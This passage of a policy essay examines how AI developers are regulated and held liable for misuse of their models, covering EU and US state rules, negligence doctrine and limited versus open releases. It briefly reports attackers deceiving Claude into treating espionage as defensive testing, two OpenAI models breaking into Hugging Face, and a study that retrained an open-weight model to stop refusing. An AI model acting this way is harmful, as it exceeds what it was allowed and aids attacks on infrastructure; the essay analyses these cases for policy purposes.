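The Code is more specific about what developers must do after an attack. If a model's involvement led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days of becoming aware of that involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough. This is the Code's shortest reporting deadline; developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. But the word "irreversible" could exclude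 a week-long water outage if the utility then restored supply, although the breach itself might be reportable.

### When Europe can enforce its rules

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

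The EU has postponed some parts of the AI Act, but not the duties on general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain "high-risk" systems now start in December 2027, and rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products now start in August 2028.

The Commission has the power to evaluate models, but it won't necessarily evaluate every one. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the evaluation unit has 36 people. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100. When a regulator relies on developers for information, it can't act until they disclose it. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog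 post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

### Federal tests and promises

The United States has no general federal law that requires a safety assessment before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed the framework on time. The tests are meant to happen before a model is widely available, but developers can decline them.

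Ten days after signing that order, the government showed that it could also use compulsion by imposing the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. It did so after the release, and there was no published standard that Anthropic could have tested against beforehand.

On 29 September, AI companies signed more voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before the standards they might apply.

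The federal government could also weaken the state laws. Cooley noted in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI legislation, but that the state laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted.

### The rules compared

| Rules | What the developer must anticipate | How sure it must be | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Foreseeable and material catastrophic risks; cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | No set level, but its statements must be honest and reasonable | Nobody before release; the state can seek penalties afterwards | In force since 1 January 2026; report due by the day of release |
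| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | A new state office receives reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | In force from 1 January 2027; report due by the day of release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | An independent auditor checks compliance once a year | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for companies that follow the Code | Systemic risks, including reasonably foreseeable harm to public safety | Sure enough to justify calling the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | The AI Office, which can test the model itself | Justification due before release; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
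| US federal framework and accord | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | No binding level | Government testers if the developer agrees; outside auditors under the accord | Framework completed by August 2026; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The three state laws cover the same risks and differ mainly in how the state learns of a problem. A developer that complies with California's law has met most of New York's requirements, and most of Illinois's until the audits begin there. The state laws differ more from the EU's Code than from each other. A developer can satisfy the state laws by accurately describing its decision to release a model, but a company that follows the Code must also justify that decision.

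A developer could comply with all the rules in the table without testing whether a person of modest skill could use its model to attack one poorly protected plant, such as the small waterworks. This is the case that best matches the official account of the 2026 attacks. The state laws probably exclude it because a person is in charge of the attack, and under the Code a developer could decide that the damage is too local to count.

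### Do the rules require proof of safety?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and parts of the EU's, as generally requiring developers to "assess and disclose" how they manage risk. That is accurate for the state laws. The California committee said that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. None of the three laws forbids a developer to release a model it considers dangerous, unless the developer's own framework does.

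A company that has signed the Code violates it if it reports an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway. In effect, the company has to make a safety case. CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

Even so, the Code doesn't require proof. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it has to justify them, and it can express its risk estimate as "moderate" or "unlikely". The Code mentions risks that a developer can "conclusively" rule out, but only as a reason to allow less advanced assessment methods. The Code is also voluntary, so a company can try to satisfy the AI Act in another way.

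### The case for disclosure

The best reason not to require proof of safety is that no amount of testing could provide it, so a law requiring it would effectively ban capable models.

A fixed test would avoid that problem but would soon be out of date. OpenAI has retired the hacking puzzles it used to identify dangerous models. If a legislature had written those puzzles into law, developers would still have to report their scores on them. A framework that the developer must review every year can change as fast as the tests do.

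Disclosure can also provide evidence for stricter rules. The California committee quoted Bengio's warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Legislators can start learning from published frameworks and incident reports before settling how dangerous the models are. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update who and what the law covers.

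Because SB 53 doesn't require developers to certify that a model is safe, they can also be more honest about their doubts. A company that estimates a 10% chance of danger can publish that figure. If the law allowed release only below 5%, the company would be tempted to find an expert who would give a lower estimate.

The approach also has political advantages. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. State representative Daniel Didech compared the bill to the safeguards governments adopted for cars, electricity and air travel instead of banning them. The comparison only partly fits, because regulators inspect and approve an aircraft design before passengers fly in it.

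### The case against relying on disclosure

Disclosure works best when the people at risk can act on it. Waterworks operators who read a worrying report about a new model can't opt out of its release the way a shopper can avoid a food after reading its label. They can disconnect exposed controllers and change weak passwords, which they should have done anyway, but they may not have time to do more if the report appears on release day.

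California's penalties are also small for companies of this size. The limit of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as "large", and 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion a year. A European fine of 3% would be $300 million for the latter company. A developer that expected to earn tens of millions of dollars from releasing a model a month earlier would have little financial reason to fear California's penalty, although it might fear the publicity.

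A third objection is that developers assess their own work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These are expert opinions, and the survey did not test whether audits work. Between 70% and 91% also favoured incident reporting, so the survey supports part of what the states have done.

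The experts endorsed audits of the model before release, which none of the three state laws requires. The Illinois auditor will instead examine the company's compliance each year. The California committee had also proposed compliance audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out.

The arguments for disclosure are convincing reasons not to demand proof that a model is safe, but much weaker reasons not to require independent testing before release. An outside team could spend two weeks trying to make a model attack a simulated plant, then publish its findings, without anyone having to certify that the model was safe. The practical obstacle is finding enough qualified testers. This was a good reason for caution in 2025, but is less persuasive now that the largest developers have promised to hire outside auditors within weeks.

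These laws would also do little directly for residents who lost their water. New York's Act expressly gives them no right to sue over a violation, but it preserves developers' duties under other laws, so residents could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

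## When does negligence law treat a stranger's misuse as foreseeable?

Suppose someone uses a general-purpose model to make a small town's water unsafe, and a resident becomes seriously ill. If the resident sues the developer for negligence, the developer will probably argue that a criminal caused the harm. American judges have accepted this defence in some cases against companies that made fertiliser, guns and aeroplanes, and rejected it in others.

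Negligence is part of tort law, the rules on when people must pay for harm they cause. Most of these rules come from court decisions, and they vary from state to state. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of general-purpose models "anemic" and argues that tort law will largely govern the physical dangers of these models until that changes.

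### The four steps of a negligence claim

According to Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, a claimant has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The jury should consider only what the defendant knew, or should have known, before the injury.
3. The breach caused the harm. The harm wouldn't have happened without it, and the connection is close enough to be what lawyers call a "proximate cause".
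4. The claimant suffered damage.

Foreseeability matters in the first three steps of a negligence claim. To decide whether a duty exists, a judge asks whether a reasonable person would have taken this kind of risk into account. To decide whether there was a breach, a jury considers how likely the harm looked beforehand. Someone else's crime usually breaks the causal link between the defendant and the harm, unless the crime was reasonably foreseeable. A developer can defeat the claim by winning on any one of these points.

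Whether a duty exists can also depend on the type of loss. *In Re September 11 Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2003), a ruling on lawsuits over the 2001 attacks, describes an earlier case about two collapses at building sites that closed busy parts of Manhattan for two weeks. In that case, New York's highest court held that the defendants owed a duty to people who suffered injury or property damage, but not to those who had only lost income. Under that rule, the resident who became ill could sue, but a café that closed for a week because it had no water probably couldn't.

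### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In the September 11 case, the airlines argued that nobody could have foreseen the attacks, because no terrorist had ever used a hijacked airliner to destroy a building. Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. It was enough that the airlines could have foreseen that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people on the ground. He found similar rules in Virginia and in Pennsylvania, where courts look for "a general type of risk" instead of the exact chain of events.

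Hellerstein cited a case that shows a limit to this liability. Petrol station attendants let a customer leave his engine running, and the car slid backwards and hit someone. The station wasn't liable, because the duty to have customers switch off their engines exists to prevent fires, not to stop badly braked cars from rolling.

JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) reports that Hellerstein later ruled for United Airlines over the collapse of Tower 7, a third World Trade Center building. The hijackers had passed through one checkpoint in Portland, flown to Boston, gone through another airline's screening and boarded that airline's plane. The plane crashed into Tower 1, whose collapse brought down Tower 7. Hellerstein held that this sequence was outside United's "range of apprehension", so United owed the claimant no duty.

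By this reasoning, the developer wouldn't have to foresee which town an attacker would choose or which valve they would open. If the developer had a duty to keep its model from helping people break into control systems, even an unusual break-in would be the kind of harm that duty exists to prevent. But if a stalker used the same gap in the filters to find a utility worker's home address, a court might treat the case like that of the car at the petrol station.

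Whether misuse counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the risk. It is foreseeable that somebody will misuse almost any capable model, but nearly every attack is unforeseeable if the description includes the town, the attacker and the script.

### The fertiliser cases

Terrorists used fertiliser as an ingredient in the bombs that damaged the World Trade Center in 1993 and destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. After each attack, people who suffered losses sued the fertiliser manufacturers, and the courts dismissed the claims before trial.

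The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public agency that owned the World Trade Center, alleged in detail that the fertiliser makers knew of earlier bombings, that a cheap additive could have made one of the products much harder to misuse, and that several European countries already restricted such products. Judge Roth (1999), in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, assumed that all this was true and still found that the makers owed no duty. The fertiliser was safe when used as fertiliser, the bombers had altered it, and the makers had no control over it after the sale.

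Roth also held that the bombing wasn't "objectively" foreseeable. The claim relied on one accidental explosion about 50 years earlier, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad. The court thought these incidents showed only a remote possibility of another attack. Roth added that foreseeability alone doesn't create a duty, because a judge must also consider fairness and public policy.

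The Oklahoma City claimants said that a speaker at an industry meeting in the early 1970s had warned the maker's representatives about malicious use. In *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*, Judge Russell (1996) accepted that the maker could have foreseen that criminals might try to make a bomb from its product. He held that this wasn't enough, because a farmers' cooperative in Kansas had sold the product as fertiliser and its typical buyer was a farmer.

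Russell applied Oklahoma's three-part test for a "supervening cause", a later event that relieves the original defendant of liability. The later event must be independent of the defendant's conduct, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. He found that the bombing met all three conditions. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998, also finding that the bombers' acts were a supervening cause.

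### Why the airline claims went ahead

The airlines cited both fertiliser cases, but Hellerstein thought they were different. Fertiliser makers couldn't control who bought their product or what buyers did with it, whereas the airlines and their security companies decided who and what got onto a plane. They screened passengers because hijackings were a known danger. As FindLaw's *Judge Hellerstein's Ruling on the September 11 Suits* explains, a landlord with a duty to put a secure lock on the front door can't escape that duty by pointing out that a burglar would have to commit a crime to get in.

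Boeing, which faced claims over two of the planes, argued that its cockpit doors were meant to give pilots privacy and that hijackers weren't their intended users. Hellerstein answered that the intended user of a locked door is the person who wants it to stay closed. If anyone who broke in counted as an unintended user, no maker of doors or locks could be liable.

In the 2003 ruling, Hellerstein had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, and he decided only that the cases could continue, not whether anyone had been careless. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit later noted that he had eventually dismissed a claim by the World Trade Center's leaseholders over the airport checkpoints.

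### Where a general-purpose model fits

A hosted model has something in common with both the fertiliser and the airline.

| | Fertiliser makers | Airlines | Developer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over users | None after the sale | Could screen every passenger | Can block requests and close accounts, but often can't tell why someone is asking |
| Source of the danger | Bombers altered a safe product | Hijackers took over a plane | An attacker directs the model, which may write the harmful code itself |
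| Earlier misuse | A few incidents over about 50 years | Many hijackings, but none used this way | AI-assisted attacks reported by federal agencies in 2026 |
| Precaution against this crime | An additive the makers allegedly could have used | Passenger screening | Refusal training, filters and monitoring |

The developer's best argument is that its model is a lawful, useful product that becomes dangerous only when someone who intends harm also has a target with weak security and a way in. Andrew Ng makes much the same point when he compares a model to an electric motor.

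This argument is weaker when the model helps to build the attack. Roth relied on a rule that the maker of a component generally isn't liable for the finished product unless the component is defective or the maker "substantially participated" in the product's design. Fertiliser makers didn't help anyone design a bomb. A model that writes a script for a particular controller, reads the error message and corrects the script has contributed much more to the finished attack. The developer could reply that its staff knew nothing about the attack, but they decided what the model would help with.

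The developer also has more control than a fertiliser maker because it processes every request. It is closer to its users than most gun makers are, because an attacker often needs only an account to use its model. Hellerstein cited a New York decision that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because each gun had passed through a distributor, a shop, a lawful buyer and an unlawful owner.

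An airport screener, however, looks for a weapon, which is easier to recognise than a bad motive. When a student and an attacker ask the same question about chlorine, the developer cannot tell them apart, much as a cooperative selling fertiliser cannot tell what a stranger intends to do with it. A court would therefore have better reason to impose a duty for requests that few honest people make, such as one for a working attack on a water controller, than for requests for ordinary programming help.

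The comparison with airlines could also discourage developers from installing filters, because filters show that a developer expected attackers. A developer without them looks more like a fertiliser maker. A court could avoid rewarding that carelessness by basing the duty on the developer's ability to control access, whether or not it had used that ability.

### The Learned Hand test

Even if the developer had a duty, it breached the duty only if it took too little care. In a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution when:

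cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

To take invented numbers, suppose a model could help someone exploit the same flaw at 100 small utilities, causing $5 million of damage at each, or $500 million in total. A better filter would eliminate the risk and cost $2 million, including the value of the honest work it would block.

| Chance of the harm without the filter | Expected harm | Should the developer add the filter? |
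|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | Yes |
| 1% | $5 million | Yes |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | No |

The answer changes at a probability of 0.4%, which is $2 million divided by $500 million. Given how little data exists on AI-assisted attacks, two competent experts could easily estimate 0.1% and 1%. The developer would be careless under the second estimate but not the first.

If the developer considers the two estimates equally likely, it should use their average, 0.55%. The expected harm is then $2.75 million, and the filter is worth its $2 million cost. A developer that used only the lower estimate would wrongly reject the filter. But even if the true chance is 1%, a filter that prevents only a third of the expected harm saves about $1.7 million, which is less than it costs.

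The exact probability of a disaster matters much less when a precaution is cheap. Spending $50,000 to have someone read suspicious requests about control systems would be justified even if that probability were 0.1%, provided it prevented more than a tenth of the expected harm. A claimant would therefore do better to identify a cheap precaution that the developer left out than to argue about the exact probability.

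The formula doesn't help a claimant who can't establish a duty. The Oklahoma City claimants used this kind of calculation to argue that the fertiliser maker owed them a duty. Russell rejected the argument because courts have used the formula mainly to decide whether a defendant breached a duty, not whether the duty existed.

### Judging after the event

A jury has to estimate how probable an attack looked beforehand, even though the jurors know it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how well people can do this. They split 76 Stanford undergraduates into three groups, and each group listened to a recording of about 30 minutes with slides. All three recordings were about a city that had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator to watch it in winter, when debris might collect under the bridge and cause a flood.

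The first group listened to a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The second listened to a trial held after the city had not hired the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The third listened to the same trial, but the judge also warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events could have turned out. All three groups had to use a cut-off probability calculated from Hand's formula.

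Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of the planning group said the city should hire the operator, while 56.9% in the two trial groups said it should have. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

The experiment had only 76 students, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be in a real jury, but Kamin and Rachlinski cite similar findings among surgeons, other doctors and voters. The direction of the effect is worrying for developers because participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability, and in the filter example, raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.5% is enough for a developer who would have counted as careful to count as careless.

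An outcome can still be evidence of how likely it was beforehand. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, points out that courts have failed to consider this evidence systematically. Suppose that, before an attack, a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance of it happening seemed equally plausible. The attack is ten times as likely if the higher figure is right, so after it happens, the probability that the higher figure is right rises from 50% to about 91%.

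A jury has two reasons to be careful with this calculation. The calculation concerns the true probability, while negligence depends on what the developer could have known. Courts also see only the releases that ended badly. If developers release 1,000 models, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to a disaster, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster even if every developer estimated its risk correctly.

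### What a developer's own records would prove

Roth reasoned that a maker's knowledge of earlier bombings proved only that this maker had foreseen the danger. New Jersey courts instead ask what a reasonable maker would have anticipated from its industry's general experience. Under this approach, one email from a worried tester might not establish that misuse was foreseeable.

Published test results are stronger evidence because they form part of the industry's general experience. OpenAI has announced that its Astra model can attack well-protected systems, and other developers have published similar findings. Together with the official warnings of August 2026, these findings are evidence of a kind the fertiliser claimants lacked, and they make it hard to argue that an AI-assisted attack on an exposed water controller is a remote possibility.

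That wouldn't necessarily win the case. Roth cited New York decisions that excused manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable. In one, a criminal had put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, four years after a similar crime. The court held that the maker had no duty to design its product to prevent criminal tampering.

Once a court accepts that there was a duty, the developer's records matter more. A memo showing that testers had found a weakness and that managers released the model without a $50,000 repair would supply most of the inputs for Hand's formula. Good records can also protect the developer. A dated estimate of 0.1%, with the tests and reasons behind it, gives the jury a better basis for judgment than hindsight. A record of 300 failed attack attempts would be evidence that the developer had looked for weaknesses, though not proof that the model was safe.

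Skipping tests to avoid creating damaging records, as lawyers might advise, is a poor strategy if competitors run such tests, because a jury can consider what the developer should have known. Still, staff may write less frankly if they expect a claimant's lawyer to read their work. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes a system of safety documentation and accountability for AI developers that borrows from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. In 2025, a RAND panel proposed, among other tools, "safe harbors", which are rules that protect a company from some liability if it meets a set standard. These could make honest records less risky to keep.

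Complying with regulations may not protect a developer from liability. Boeing argued that its doors had met federal requirements, but Hellerstein said the regulator's later account of those requirements didn't settle the full extent of Boeing's duty to the public. Breaking a regulation can help a claimant, since some courts treat the violation itself as carelessness. But Russell explained that the rule must be meant to prevent the type of injury the claimant suffered and to protect people like the claimant. The state AI laws mainly address much larger catastrophes, so they might not help a resident of one small town.

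### Liability without carelessness

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 study by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, examines developers' liability both when their models cause large-scale harm and when other people use the models to cause it. It concludes that misuse by third parties exposes developers to significant liability, but that courts in different states may treat such misuse very differently. The contrast between the fertiliser and airline rulings makes that variation plausible.

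Some scholars would hold AI developers strictly liable, which means they would pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* presents law professor Gabriel Weil's position that courts should treat the creation of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, which already carry strict liability.

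Strict liability has an advantage when the probability of harm is disputed. A developer that persuades a jury to accept 0.1% pays nothing under the Hand test, but under strict liability it pays regardless of the jury's estimate. It therefore has a reason to find out the true probability before release.

Strict liability works less well for misuse, because a claimant still has to prove causation. Both groups of fertiliser claimants also sued under product liability rules that didn't require carelessness, and they lost those claims too. In the Oklahoma City case, the maker argued that strict liability for explosives falls on the people who use them, not the companies that make them. A developer could make the same argument about an attacker who uses its model.

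A developer might also be unable to pay. Noema points out that compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt any company and exceed any plausible insurance. Weil proposes allowing punitive damages in smaller cases where something much worse could easily have happened, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still has money. After September 11, Congress instead limited many defendants' liability to their insurance coverage and created a public fund whose claimants didn't have to prove fault.

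Critics worry that developers would face unlimited claims for other people's crimes and would withhold useful products. New York's highest court shared part of this concern in the gun case, warning that a broad duty could make companies pay sums with little relation to any reduction in illegal guns. The objection is stronger against strict liability than against a negligence rule that requires only precautions worth their cost. It is also uncertain how much either rule would reduce the danger. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 experts because the effectiveness of legal and policy measures remained unclear.

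### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

When Hellerstein decided that the airlines owed a duty, he asked, among other things, who could best protect against the risk. Several parties might be best able to protect a waterworks against an attack.

The utility can often take precautions at the lowest cost. Suppose checking for exposed controllers costs $200 and securing one costs $2,000. If an exposed utility has a 0.1% chance of a $5 million attack, the expected loss is $5,000, so spending $2,200 is justified. Securing the controller also works against attackers who use a different model or no AI.

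Nationwide, however, the developer's filter costs less than checking and securing the utilities. Checking all 49,000 community water systems would cost $9.8 million, and if one in fifty were exposed, securing those 980 would add about $2 million. The filter costs $2 million and helps every utility at once, but only against people using that model.

The makers of industrial controllers are in a position like Boeing's, because their equipment should help keep intruders out. A safer design would protect new plants, but many old controllers will remain in use for years. If an attacker could have got the same script from another developer's free model, the developer whose model was used will argue that its carelessness made no difference. A test of uplift could therefore become evidence about causation.

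Courts can let claims proceed against more than one of these parties. Hellerstein allowed claims against the airlines, Boeing and the owners of the World Trade Center. The owners argued that they had no duty to guard against an unprecedented crime, but he answered that landlords must take reasonable precautions against fire, whoever starts it. A utility similarly has reason to prepare for a pump failure, whether the cause is a hacker or a storm. A utility owned by a town may claim government immunity, as the Port Authority did. The outcome can depend on whether the utility was acting like a private business or performing a government function such as policing.

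What the developer should do also depends on what the utilities have done. If they had all secured their controllers, and so reduced the chance of the $500 million harm from 1% to 0.2%, the $2 million filter would prevent only $1 million of expected harm. But a careful developer would have to estimate its risk from the defences that actually exist, without counting repairs that utilities ought to have made and haven't. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, then withdrew the instruction that October after three states and two water industry associations challenged it in court. The intrusions of 2026 showed that many utilities were still exposed.

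## Does a limited or open release change what must be known first?

A developer can decide who gets its model and whether it can later withdraw it, though it can't decide how well a town protects its pumps. The harder a release is to undo, the longer a mistake keeps doing damage, so the more certain the developer needs to be beforehand.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model would lead to ten extra attacks a month on small utilities, at $5 million each, for a total of $50 million a month. Withholding a harmless model would again cost $50 million in lost benefits. The expected loss *L* now depends on how long the attacks continue, and the earlier formula, *B* / (*B* + *L*), gives a different limit for each kind of release.

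| Release | Time until the attacks stop | Loss if the model is dangerous | Release if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, and the developer notices misuse quickly | 1 month | $50 million | 50% |
| Hosted, and the developer notices misuse slowly | 10 months | $500 million | 9% |
| Open-weight | 24 months, when utilities have repaired the weaknesses | $1.2 billion | 4% |

A developer that estimates a 10% chance of danger could release the model if it were confident of catching misuse within a month, but not if that would take ten months. It certainly shouldn't publish the weights on the same evidence. Being able to withdraw a model is therefore much less useful to a company that monitors its users poorly.

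No release is completely reversible. Switching off a model doesn't repair a damaged waterworks, and others may already have copied some of the model's abilities. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to "distill" its Claude models, which means using their answers to train a competing model. A rival could then release a model with similar abilities and no safeguards. Even a model limited to a handful of approved users could become available to anyone if a thief copied its weights.

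### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Limited release keeps the number of users small while the developer learns more. Anthropic chose this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it started Project Glasswing. The project gives selected organisations the model so they can repair important software before attackers have something similar. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Most are technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike, but they also include the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

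Few of the first partners ran physical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company that makes a small waterworks' controllers might therefore qualify, even though the waterworks itself would be far too small.

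Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found over ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may come from extra effort by Mozilla as well as the better model, but fixing 271 flaws still benefits Firefox users.

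### What real use taught

A laboratory test can measure whether a model finds a flaw that testers planted, but not how many flaws remain in working software or what happens after the model reports them.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 90.6% were genuine, but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%. The model often overrated severity, which a developer would want to know before treating a model's own count as a measure of its ability.

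More importantly, people couldn't repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often unpaid, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code went faster. Customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

By November the backlog looked worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a scanner that relies on maintainers to check its findings.

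The count of 217 by VulnCheck, a company that sells security information, covers only part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because the count omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of everything Glasswing achieved. Outsiders have to take much of the rest on trust, which the security specialist Schneier complained about in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He thought the project was good publicity, and he rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

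The slow repairs weaken the case for a wider release. If the developer had assumed that defenders would use a six-month head start to fix most of the flaws the model found, the limited release would have shown that this was wrong before any attacker had the model. Repairs probably take even longer at a waterworks, where the manufacturer has to write the fix and the utility then has to schedule a shutdown to install it.

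A developer learns very little about misuse from a limited release, because approved partners have no reason to disguise their requests or hunt for jailbreaks. A year without an incident among 200 vetted organisations wouldn't show what millions of unvetted users would do.

Anthropic had to settle that question another way when it split its next model into the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. On 2 June it still said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough. The company may have finished its testing in between, but outsiders could not tell what had changed.

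The two-part arrangement has continued. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, and security teams can apply for access through a verification programme. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same model with its safeguards on. Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping covers Mythos by default, so trusted users are monitored too.

### General release and the November pause

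Monitoring catches some misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the attackers deceived Claude into treating the work as defensive testing and used it for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could find the campaign because the attackers were using a model it ran. By then, the attackers had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few.

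The record of that campaign helps explain why a company that can switch off its model might still hold it back. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that filter out misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

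The headline of Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, conflates two decisions. Ortutay reported that the six-week delay applies to training the next model and that no particular incident prompted it. The pause on release depends on the filters and has no fixed length.

Ending the pause when a condition is met is better than ending it on a set date, because waiting six weeks does not protect a waterworks if the filters are no better at the end. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument about OpenAI's own pause in August, saying that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Axios added that nothing guarantees they will. If Anthropic published the standard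 its filters have to reach, outsiders could judge whether it ended the pause because the filters had improved or because a competitor had released something.

Delaying a release also harms customers less than withdrawing the model later. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost it without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, without any contractual remedy. A utility that relied on the model to check its systems would have lost that help. As more users come to depend on a model, withdrawing it does more harm and the developer will be more reluctant to do it, so a release may be much harder to reverse after a year than in its first week.

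*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them. That holds for a hosted model but not for published weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objected that earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that attackers can retrain.

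They therefore modified the model as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking. The hacking training used 264 puzzles, mostly from school and college competitions, and they kept professional-level puzzles for the final test.

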